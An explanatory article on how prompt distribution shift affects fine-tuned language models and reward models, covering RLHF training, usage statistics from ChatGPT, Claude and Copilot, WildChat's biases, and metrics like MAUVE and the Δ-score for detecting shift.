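# How Language Models and Reward Models Cope When Users' Prompts Move to New Subjects and Languages

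## What is a prompt distribution, and what does it mean for it to shift?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces words likely to come next. A prompt is the text a user gives it, anything from a one-line question to a long document with an instruction at the end. A prompt distribution is how often each kind of prompt appears in a collection of prompts. Prompt shift is a difference between the prompts a model receives in use and the prompts its developer used for fine-tuning, the much smaller round of training after the initial training that turns the model into an assistant.

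OpenAI published an early example of such a count in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how the company built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors sorted customers' prompts by use. Requests to generate text, such as a short story, made up 45.6%, open questions 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2%, chat 8.4%, summarising 4.2% and extracting information from a supplied text 1.9%. The dataset was over 96% English. Sorting the same prompts by subject or language would give a different distribution, and a shift that is obvious in one distribution can be missed in another.

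Two sets of prompts can cover much the same tasks and still differ a lot in how often each task appears. FLAN and T0, two academic collections of the time, were weighted towards tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly a million examples from each collection. On customers' prompts, both versions did slightly worse than a GPT-3 fine-tuned on about 13,000 prompts from customers and contractors. The mix of prompts may not be the only reason, since the example answers also came from different sources.

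### How a text-continuer becomes an assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of mostly web text. Nobody chooses prompts at this stage, although the text happens to contain many questions.

The result, a base model, has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and an international convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, also named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

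Developers first use prompts in supervised fine-tuning. The developer picks a set of prompts, gets a good answer to each from people or another model, and continues training with the same next-token rule. The developer usually leaves the prompt's tokens out of the loss calculation, so the model learns to answer the prompts rather than predict them. Lambert says the best prompts resemble the tasks the model will later face, which assumes the developer can foresee those tasks.

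At first, OpenAI had few customer instructions to train on because customers rarely sent them to the ordinary GPT-3, so the contractors wrote the earliest prompts themselves. Once a first version of InstructGPT existed, the company collected up to 200 prompts per user from its Playground, a web page for trying models out. It took none from customers' finished products. So even for the original InstructGPT, the prompts in the fine-tuning data differed from at least some of the prompts in use.

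The developer next trains a reward model, which scores each answer. For InstructGPT, contractors took 33,000 prompts and ranked four to nine answers to each, all from the company's own models, from best to worst. The developer splits each ranking into pairs (nine answers yield 36) and trains the reward model to predict which answer in each pair people preferred.

The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry formula. It gives every answer a hidden strength $p > 0$, and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at $p_A/(p_A + p_B)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any number, turns this into

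$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two points about 0.88. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the human comparisons. The loss for a pair is about 0.13 when the reward model scores the preferred answer two points higher than the other, and about 2.13 when it scores it two points lower. In the second case, training pushes the scores towards the opposite order.

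Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding ten to every score changes none of them, and a score of 5 means nothing by itself. The comparisons also constrain the scores only for the prompts and answers people looked at and for similar ones. The reward model still returns a score for any text, and on an unfamiliar prompt, meaning one poorly represented in the fine-tuning data, that score can be wrong without looking any different.

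The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, a name people also use for the whole recipe). The developer supplies more prompts, 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, this time without any human answers or rankings. The model writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

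Here $x$ is a prompt from the set $D$, $y$ is an answer, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the frozen copy. Without the penalty, the model would drift towards any text that gets a high score, even if the text is bad.

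The $x \sim D$ is the part of the objective that matters for prompt shift, because it makes the whole objective an average over the prompts in $D$. If one prompt in a thousand concerns tax law, tax law contributes a thousandth of the objective. If no prompt does, neither the reward nor the penalty directly affects answers about tax law, and the model's behavior on that subject is a side effect of training on other things.

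Training recipes have grown a good deal since 2022, but in all the ones described here somebody still has to choose the prompts. Tülu 3 used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning and about a million pairs of answers for preference training. It then added reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers, where a verifier (a program that checks an answer by rule or by running it) replaces the reward model. Several 2026 recipes that Lambert describes train a separate specialist model for each domain, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and then use the specialists as teachers for one final model. Rewards also no longer come only from human comparisons. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) also lists fixed rules, compilers and LLM judges, which are general language models instructed to grade answers.

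### What can change, and what stays put

Statisticians named these problems long before chatbots existed. Suppose $P(x)$ is how often each input occurs and $P(y \mid x)$ describes the right answer to a given input. In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ does not. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then shown cartoons. A cartoon cat should still be labeled a cat, but the program has never seen one.

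*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) defines "natural prompt distribution shift" as a measurable change in the prompts users send after a model's release, relative to the prompts in its fine-tuning data. Requiring the change to be measurable is useful because much earlier work on robustness just assumed that two datasets differed.

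A standard correction for covariate shift weights each training example by how common its kind is in use, divided by how common it was in training. A subject with 1% of the training prompts and 5% of the traffic gets a weight of five. A subject missing from training is a worse problem than a rare one, because its weight would be infinite and there are no examples to apply it to.

Concept shift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, so the same input now has a different right answer. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States, so a system that learned the word in one region gets it wrong in another. Job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change over time. Concept shift is harder to spot because the inputs may not change at all. If everyone swapped the words "cat" and "dog" overnight, photographs of the animals would not change,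 and someone would have to collect new labels to discover that the old ones were all wrong.

The people who supply the labels can change too, even when the right answer has not. A teacher marking forty essays in an evening may be stricter with the last ten than with the first, though the essays are no worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as "annotator drift", separately from shift in the model's outputs, and suggests periodic audits. (Textbooks also use the term "label shift", for something else: a change in how common each label is, as when a disease spreads but its symptoms stay the same.)

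People don't always judge the same case the same way. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 such pairs, and six of the pairs came back twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people would not recognise them. Among the 404 participants who completed at least three sessions, all within about two weeks, people departed from their own usual choice on a repeated pair 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some participants seemed to have settled on a simpler rule that weighed fewer facts about each patient, while others' answers just looked noisy. A developer would probably want to follow a considered change of mind and ignore fatigue, but both appear in the labels as the same person giving a different answer. Allocating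 kidneys is very different from rating a chatbot's answers, so the percentages may not carry over.

Standards can also change on purpose. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Contractors could therefore prefer an answer under one set of instructions and reject the same answer to the same harmful request under the other.

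### Prompt shift and response shift

A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer, and either can differ from its training data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested these two shifts separately in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. For prompt shift, they trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The same people had labelled both sets, so a change of judges could not explain any difference in results. For response shift, they kept to one source of prompts and had a different model, Llama 3 8B, write the answers. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) had already shifted prompts, answers or both, including by changing their language.

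Response shift can occur even if the users don't change, because training produces it. The reward model is trained on people's comparisons of answers from an early version of the language model. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model, and its answers move away from the ones people compared. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as covariate shift in the reward model's inputs. It argues that if a reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, training will find the best approximation for the early answers, which may not be the best one for later answers. Even with unlimited comparisons of early answers, the procedure may not produce the best language model.

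In practice, prompts and answers tend to shift together. When users take up a new subject, for example, the answers use new vocabulary too. An experiment that changes both at once can show that a reward model got worse, but not which change caused the decline.

### Absent from fine-tuning is not unknown to the model

iMerit's *Scaling RLHF Pipelines*, an article by a company that sells data labelling, illustrates prompt shift with a model fine-tuned on general-knowledge questions whose users start asking about smart contracts or policies on AI-generated content. It gives no measurements for either subject, but the pair is a good one. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold and pay out money by itself. A question about one is mostly a case of covariate shift: the subject is new to the fine-tuning data, but whether a given piece of code does its job does not depend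 on when the user asks. Rules on AI-generated content add concept shift, since a legislature or a platform can amend a rule and so change the right answer to a question that users were already asking.

A model fine-tuned without a single prompt on smart contracts has very likely still learned something about them from its pretraining text, which is far larger than its fine-tuning data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the sizes for two open models. SmolLM3 had 8 trillion tokens in the main stage of pretraining and 37.5 billion in all the training that followed the pretraining stages, a ratio of more than 200 to 1. For Olmo 3 7B the figures were 5.93 trillion and 45 billion, about 130 to 1. Pretraining data also includes plenty of code. The Stack v2, a public collection of code for pretraining, holds about 900 billion tokens in over 600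 programming languages, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), which is twenty times Olmo's 45 billion. A collection that broad probably includes the languages people write smart contracts in.

InstructGPT was an early hint that a small amount of fine-tuning can help a model follow instructions on subjects and in languages that the fine-tuning data barely covers. Its data contained very few instructions about code or in languages other than English, yet it could summarise code, answer questions about code, and sometimes follow instructions in other languages. Plain GPT-3 could also do these things, but only with more careful prompting. Ouyang and colleagues found this through informal probing, which is enough to show that the transfer happens but gives little indication of how often.

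Researchers disagree about what fine-tuning adds. On one view, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning only teaches it which style and format to use. If so, leaving a subject out of the fine-tuning data should make the model's answers on it less polished but do little other harm. Lambert partly agrees. He thinks fine-tuning mostly draws out what the base model already contains, and points to OLMoE, a small open model whose average on common tests rose from 35 to 48 when its makers redid only the training after pretraining. But he rejects the word "superficial", because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, and its scores then rise on a range of reasoning tests. He expects the idea that fine-tuning draws out existing abilities to hold for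 light fine-tuning, but to fit less well as developers devote a larger share of their computing power to the stages after pretraining.

How much protection pretraining gives is an open question, according to Seegmiller and Preum. But pretraining can't protect against changes that came after the date when the developer stopped collecting text. If a rule on AI-generated content passed after that date, it is missing from both the pretraining text and the fine-tuning data, and the model has seen only the old rule, perhaps in thousands of copies.

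## How much do users' prompts change, and who changes them?

People outside OpenAI can't read ChatGPT's traffic, so the best public record of it is the company's own counts. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model read each message, with up to ten earlier ones for context, and gave it one of 24 labels, which were grouped into seven topics. No person read any messages. The sample covers adults on personal plans, free or paid. It leaves out company accounts, logged-out users and anyone who had told OpenAI not to train on their messages.

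OpenAI now publishes these counts regularly as Signals. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that version 3.0, from October 2026, is based on a million messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026. Southern (2026) adds in *ChatGPT Data* that about one message in five is now a request for information, roughly the same share as writing, and that the rise in information requests is smaller than in the earlier data.

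| Share of messages | Chatterji and colleagues, mid-2024 | Mid-2025 | Signals 3.0, July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | about 29% | about 29% | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | – | about 20% |
| Technical help | 12% | about 5% | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Multimedia | 2% | just over 7% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Related to work | 47% | 27% | 51.6% | 32.2% |

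The two series already differed by several points in mid-2024, so comparing the 27% from mid-2025 in one with the 32.2% from September 2026 in the other doesn't show that work use recovered. The classifier's instructions are the same in both, so the difference presumably comes from the sampling or from the model that applied the labels. The change within each series can be trusted, and in both the work share fell by about 20 points.

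A category's share of prompts can fall while the number of prompts in it grows. Between June 2024 and June 2025, ChatGPT's daily messages grew from 451 million to 2.6 billion. Work messages fell from 47% to 27% of the total but more than tripled in number, from 213 million to 716 million a day. If the model had a weakness on work tasks, users ran into it more often in 2025 than in 2024, even though it had less effect on the average over all prompts.

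The standard correction for covariate shift, which reweights training examples to match new traffic, illustrates the size of the change. If a developer had picked fine-tuning prompts to match traffic in July 2024, matching September 2026 would require a weight of 4.4 for multimedia prompts (mostly making and analysing images), 0.34 for technical help and 1.08 for practical guidance. Of the large categories, practical guidance therefore kept nearly the same share of traffic, while technical help fell to about a third of its old share.

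The people changed as well. According to Rijo, users with typically feminine first names sent 42.2% of messages in July 2024 and 51.8% in September 2026. The share from 18- to 24-year-olds fell from 39.3% to 30.6%, and the share from people aged 65 or over tripled, though only to 2.7%. Language has moved further still. InstructGPT's data was nearly all English, but according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of active users write mainly in some other language. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic lead. Among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have grown fastest, relative to their July 2023 shares. (These are counts of people, so they don't give the language mix of the prompts.)

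OpenAI's own product launches cause some of the change. Multimedia requests spiked in April 2025, when ChatGPT gained new image-generation features, and then settled at a higher level than before. A year later, OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia made up 7.8% of messages after that release, and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. A developer can anticipate this kind of prompt shift because it knows its own launch dates.

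### Drift, seasons and prompts that moved elsewhere

Claude's usage data show how hard it is to tell a lasting trend from a seasonal change. For the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared a week in February 2026 with its previous sample, from November 2025. On Claude.ai, the chat product, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes these changes to students in some countries being on winter break and to a rise in sign-ups from around February, which brought in more casual users.

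Work is the remaining category, so its share must have stayed at about 46%. If coursework had shrunk and the balance between work and personal use had stayed the same, both would have grown in proportion, and personal use would have reached 38%. It rose seven points to 42%, so about three of those points could come from the drop in coursework alone. The other four require personal use to have grown relative to work, which fits the explanation about casual newcomers, although students on holiday may also chat more.

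For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic replaced the one-week samples with continuous sampling and found large changes within single days and weeks. Personal use makes up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, so the mix changes about twice as much between a Friday and a Saturday as it did between November and February. Recipe requests are 2.3 times as common at six in the evening as on average. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. They remained about as common on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th.

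A one-week sample averages out differences between weekdays and weekends, but not those caused by the school year or the tax year. The simplest remedy is to compare the same time of year. Chatterji and colleagues compared ChatGPT use in one summer with the next, so the effect of holidays should roughly cancel, and writing's share of use still fell by 12 percentage points. In the Signals data, practical guidance has been the largest category in every month since March 2025, both during and outside school terms. These changes in ChatGPT use look like lasting drift.

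Seasonal swings still matter to developers. A developer that collected its fine-tuning prompts in May would see tax questions at an eighth of their mid-April rate, so every April the model would get tax questions far more often than they appeared in its fine-tuning data.

Much of the apparent decline in coding prompts is a move to another product. Technical help on ChatGPT fell by about two-thirds, but OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out companies' accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and warns that the data probably underrepresents technical use. Anthropic reports that between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API, the interface through which other programs call the model. These tasks still made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations after the fall.

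Prompts change form when coding work moves from chat to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In chat, a person might have pasted in a function and asked what was wrong with it. Claude Code splits a job into many smaller calls, so the model gets a stream of short requests that a program has assembled. Someone who studied only the chat logs would wrongly conclude that people had lost interest in code, and would miss this new kind of prompt.

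### New users or new habits?

Suppose half of existing users' prompts are for work, compared with a fifth of newcomers' prompts. If newcomers grow from none of the traffic to half of it, the work share falls from 50% to 35% without anyone changing their habits. The same fall would happen with no newcomers if existing users cut their own work share to 35%, so we can't tell from the overall share alone which change occurred.

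In general, let $w_g$ be the share of all prompts that group $g$ sends, and $s_g$ the share of that group's prompts that are for work. The overall work share is $S = \sum_g w_g s_g$, and its change over time splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Delta S = \sum_g \bar{s}_g\,\Delta w_g \;+\; \sum_g \bar{w}_g\,\Delta s_g,$$

where a bar means the average of the before and after values. The first sum is the effect of a different mix of users, and the second is the effect of different behavior inside each group. A developer should care which one is larger. If newcomers drive the change, the logs of loyal users are a poor guide to next year's prompts.

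Chatterji and colleagues conclude that the work share of ChatGPT use fell mainly because use changed within each group of users, not because new users joined. They grouped users by sign-up date and tracked each group's non-work share. Later groups did use ChatGPT more for non-work purposes, so newcomers account for some of the change. But if newcomers were the main cause, the non-work share among people who had joined by mid-2024 should have stayed roughly flat. Instead, it rose almost in step with the overall share.

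Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They ran a classifier on all 812,650 conversations that 11,905 people had between April and September 2024, the period in which those people first appeared. They split each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last. They also sampled about 1,000 conversations a day to represent the whole population.

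As a group, Copilot users changed what they asked for a lot in six months. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations, more involved information gathering rose from 12.7% to 19.2%, and requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users changed little. Their messages became 6 to 10% more complex, by a measure based on sentence length, and people who used Copilot on ten days or fewer showed no significant change in what they asked it to do. Compared with these individual changes, the population changes were about three times as large, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. Heavy users already differed from light users in their first conversations, so they hadn't simply learned their habits over time.

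The study's design probably inflates the population trend. To find new users, Hicke and Tomlinson excluded everyone who had used Copilot between January and March, then drew the population sample from the remaining users. In early April, the sample contains only people in their first days of use, most of whom will rarely return. By September, it also includes heavy users who started in earlier months and kept coming back. The sample would therefore drift somewhat towards heavy users' habits even if every month's newcomers were alike.

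The study includes a check that avoids most of this problem. Among people active on only one to four days, those who joined later already behaved differently from those who joined earlier, which is decent evidence that the newcomers themselves were changing. The check isn't perfect, because someone who joined in mid-September and had been active on four days by the end of the month might have gone on to become a heavy user.

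Can both results be right? Mostly, I think the answer lies in what each study counted.

Chatterji and colleagues counted messages, so the overall mix for a group of users can change even if no one in the group changes what they use ChatGPT for. Suppose two people signed up in the same month, and one sends ten work prompts a day while the other sends ten personal ones. If the second person starts sending thirty personal prompts a day, the pair's non-work share rises from 50% to 75%. If the first person quits, it rises to 100%. This kind of shift may have happened, because messages per active user rose in every sign-up group.

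The studies also measured different behavior on different products. Hicke and Tomlinson looked at the kind of task and the subject, but not at whether the use was for work. Copilot in 2024 was part of a search engine, and most people used it like one. Six months may also be too short for habits to change.

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, had a much longer window. They recruited 300 people who requested their full ChatGPT histories from OpenAI and donated them, about 138,000 conversations between December 2022 and January 2026. GPT-4o labelled the topic of each conversation, and the authors arrived at 40 broad topics. They then measured how widely each person's conversations spread with the Shannon index,

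$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the fraction of a person's conversations on topic $k$. Someone who only ever asks about programming scores 0, and someone who divides their conversations equally among $n$ topics scores $\ln n$. The average rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. With natural logarithms, that is like going from 2.7 equally used topics to 5.5.

These people's habits did broaden, but they are an unusual group. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which rules out anyone who tried ChatGPT for one purpose and left. The index also tends to rise when a person simply has more conversations. For example, someone with three conversations in a month can't score above $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, however varied their interests.

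Copilot users, by contrast, brought 10 to 30% fewer distinct tasks and subjects in the last quarter of their active days than in the first, perhaps because they had tried various things and kept what worked. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT users have tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up, but this count is cumulative. If a person translates one letter in the first month and never translates anything again, translation still counts. The total can therefore keep rising while the range of things a person does each month shrinks.

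In a fourth comparison, Claude users who had signed up a year earlier devoted 38% of their conversations to personal use, against 44% for the newest users. Anthropic points out that this gap could reflect who signs up early, and that the earlier group excludes people who stopped using Claude. The gap is still consistent with newcomers shifting the mix towards personal use, as later sign-ups did on ChatGPT.

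The evidence that newcomers bring different prompts is fairly strong, since it appears on all three products. The traffic from established ChatGPT users has also clearly changed. It is much less certain whether individual users changed their habits or those with broader habits just started sending more messages. The best evidence for changed habits comes from 300 committed users.

### The trouble with WildChat

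Companies rarely release users' prompts, so researchers who need the text tend to use WildChat. Its conversations come from a free chatbot on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's models, and visitors could use it in return for agreeing to have their conversations collected and shared. One version of the dataset, WildChat-4.8M, covers spring 2023 to July 2025. Researchers have fine-tuned models on WildChat and built benchmarks from it, and even Chatterji and colleagues used it to check their classifiers against human judgement.

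WildChat's visitors ask for different things than ordinary users do. Hicke and Tomlinson compared light users (people active on ten days or fewer) in WildChat and Copilot. Programming made up 14.5% of these users' conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, and creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%. Travel was more common in Copilot, at 3.2% compared with 0.6% in WildChat. WildChat as a whole most resembles Copilot's heaviest users, by a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. People who find a chatbot on Hugging Face are probably already familiar with AI, which may explain the resemblance.

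Few of these "power users" appear in WildChat more than once. Karnam and colleagues found that about 95% of its users have only one conversation on record, and just 837 out of 2.6 million were as active as the volunteers in their own study had to be. This is partly because WildChat identifies people by a scrambled version of their internet address, so one person on a phone and a laptop can count as two. WildChat's users resemble heavy users in what they ask for, but the data is poorly suited to tracking how any one person changes. Users also know that others will read their conversations, which may affect what they ask.

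Some prompts were not typed by a person. Hicke and Tomlinson called a conversation "templated" if its first 500 characters appeared in at least 100 conversations. Templated conversations make up 39% of WildChat-4.8M. The most common template appears in about 200,000 conversations and sets up a chatbot persona for a group on Blockman Go, a gaming app. Another asks for image descriptions to feed into the image generator Midjourney. Most of the top templates appear in bursts after September 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson ended their main analysis at that point.

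Programs that send prompts automatically can seriously distort measurements of prompt shift. A comparison of WildChat's 2023 and 2025 prompts could find a huge change largely because a few such programs had begun using the service.

The Australian part of WildChat may be an example. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, classified 37,845 conversations. Self-expression, which covers chitchat, personal reflection and role play, stayed mostly below 10% through 2023 and 2024, then rose to 34% in January 2025 and 60% in June. Ma and colleagues suggest that people may have broadened their use as they got to know the system, or that better models played a part. But the conversations labelled as greetings and chitchat averaged only 1.05 turns, which would be strange if people wanted company but normal if a program were submitting each line of a group chat as a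 new conversation. The persona template could therefore explain the Australian jump, though nobody has checked whether it does.

The share of work use also differs between the datasets. Ma and colleagues classified 61.1% of the Australian conversations in WildChat as work, against 37.3% for ChatGPT worldwide in the Signals data. At least some of this gap probably comes from WildChat rather than from Australians' habits, because WildChat samples from the United States (51.0%), Canada (53.0%) and China (83.8%) were also well above the worldwide figure, though Britain's (40.9%) was much closer to it.

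WildChat is still useful. Its templates are easy to remove, and the trends that Hicke and Tomlinson found in it remained after the templates were removed. Researchers who want to know how a model copes with an unfamiliar prompt can use real prompts from any source. WildChat becomes misleading when someone treats its proportions, or their change over time, as those of the general public.

### Subjects too small to see

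None of these usage records gives the share of prompts about smart contracts or about rules on AI-generated content, because the labels are too broad. In the list that OpenAI published with the first version of Signals, a question about a smart contract could go under computer programming, tutoring or specific information, depending on how the user worded it. A question about whether an advert must disclose an AI-made picture would probably go under specific information, which also covers sports results. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) describes 165 finer categories, but these are work activities, such as preparing teaching materials, and cut across subjects. Copilot's 30 subject areas include programming and "law and politics" but don't divide them further.

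A new subject can therefore grow quickly with little effect on the published figures. Computer programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 paper. If smart contracts had been 0.1% of all messages and tripled, with nothing else changing, programming would have risen only to about 4.4%, and readers couldn't have told why from the monthly totals. Similarly, Anthropic found that almost every task in its February 2026 sample had already appeared in an earlier one, but its task categories can hide new subjects. They come from O*NET, a US government database of what people do in their jobs, and writing software counts as the same kind of task whether the program runs a website or holds someone's money on a blockchain.

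The samples are large enough to study rare subjects. In a million messages a month, a subject with a 0.1% share would turn up about a thousand times, and someone would only have to set the classifier to look for it. Ma and colleagues did something similar when they ran a separate classifier to pick out conversations about Australian matters. It found 1,288, including 144 about law or government, some of which asked about the Privacy Act and consumer law. The same method would find conversations about smart contracts in any log that a developer holds.

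## How can a developer measure the shift and notice it in time?

A developer can count prompts about smart contracts only if it already knows to look for them. To notice an unexpected subject, it needs a measure that works directly on the prompts, without a list of subjects. Seegmiller and Preum used four such measures. Each takes a set of prompts from the fine-tuning data and a set from later use, and gives one number for how much the two sets differ.

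They tried the measures on the first messages of about 479,000 English conversations in WildChat, from April 2023 to May 2024. In 64 comparisons, the new prompts came from a later period than the training prompts. In 56, the new prompts came from a different group of users, grouped by roughly when they had arrived and how many prompts a day they sent. In 72, the new prompts came from a different place, such as Tokyo instead of Michigan. Another 72 compared random samples of the whole collection to show how much difference chance alone produces. Each side of a comparison had 1,000 prompts.

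| New prompts differ by | MAUVE | Δ-score | Perplexity (rescaled) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance only | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.0086 | 0.57 |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.0075 | 0.49 |
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.0100 | 0.24 |
| Geography | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.0186 | 0.16 |
| More shift means | lower | lower | higher | lower |

All four put geography first, then time, then user group.

### What the four measures compute

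MAUVE and the Δ-score both start from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Texts with similar meanings usually get similar numbers. Seegmiller and Preum computed each prompt's embedding by averaging the language model's internal values over all the tokens in the prompt.

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed their measure to compare machine-written text with human text, but it works on any two sets. It pools all the embeddings, sorts them into clusters, and counts what fraction of each set falls into each cluster. This gives two histograms, $P$ for the training prompts and $Q$ for the new ones. The KL divergence between them would be infinite if some cluster held prompts from only one set, so MAUVE compares each histogram with a blend of both, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda) Q$. As $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1, the points

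$$\big(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}\big)$$

trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. Identical histograms score 1. With $c = 5$, the value that Pillutla and colleagues recommend, two sets with no cluster in common score about 0.004. The geography average of 0.05 is therefore close to the bottom of the scale.

MAUVE scores near zero are hard to tell apart. In *SOL*, Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) tested MAUVE on averaged embeddings, the type that Seegmiller and Preum used. Inserting a meaningless marker at a rate of only 10% pushed the score almost to zero, where it no longer separated moderate from severe damage. The text may well have shifted more across geography than over time, but scores of 0.05 for geography and 0.54 for time don't mean that it shifted ten times as much.

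MAUVE also depends on the number of samples and clusters. In the tests in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), every text generator scored better with 128 samples than with 1,024, and one fell from fourth place to eighth as the sample grew. This is probably because the number of clusters is usually set to a tenth of the number of samples, so a small sample produces a coarse histogram that hides real differences. A developer who compares 500 prompts from March with 5,000 from April could see a shift that comes entirely from the sample size.

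The Δ-score asks how typical the new prompts are of the training set. Seegmiller and Preum (2023), in *Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings*, define the "depth" of a text $x$ in a collection $F$ as 2 minus its average cosine distance from the texts in $F$, where cosine distance is small when two embeddings point in similar directions. A text near the middle of the collection has a high depth. The Δ-score is then

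$$\Delta = \Pr\big[D(X, F) \le D(Y, F)\big],$$

where $X$ is a random training prompt and $Y$ a random new one. If the new prompts are just as typical as the training prompts, each wins half the time and the score is 0.5. For geography, the new prompt was at least as typical 37% of the time. The measure doesn't need much data: in 20 repeated draws of 500 texts a side, the estimates had a standard deviation of only 0.009.

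A small new subject has little effect on the Δ-score. If 2% of traffic moves to a new subject whose prompts are all less typical than any training prompt, and the rest stays the same, the score falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. The scores of Seegmiller and Preum's random samples varied by about that much. The score can also stay the same when users replace one atypical subject with another that is equally atypical. The result can depend on which model produces the embeddings, too. For the shifts over time, Llama 3 8B's embeddings gave 0.496, almost no shift, while those of the two Qwen models gave 0.418 and 0.405.

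Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned a model on the training prompts and their answers, then measured its perplexity on the new prompts. The published averages can't be raw perplexities, which are never below 1, so only their relative sizes can be interpreted. The average for shifts in geography was about twice the random baseline. The average for shifts in time was slightly above the baseline, and the average for shifts between user groups was below it, as if prompts from a different group were easier to predict than a random sample. The standard deviations were about as large as the averages.

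The paper suggests that perplexity moved so little because pretraining can make a prompt easy to predict even if the fine-tuning data had nothing like it. The fine-tuning may be another reason. It was light, with a single pass over at most 10,000 examples that adjusted only a small set of added weights, and it may have left the prompts' tokens out of the loss, as is usual.

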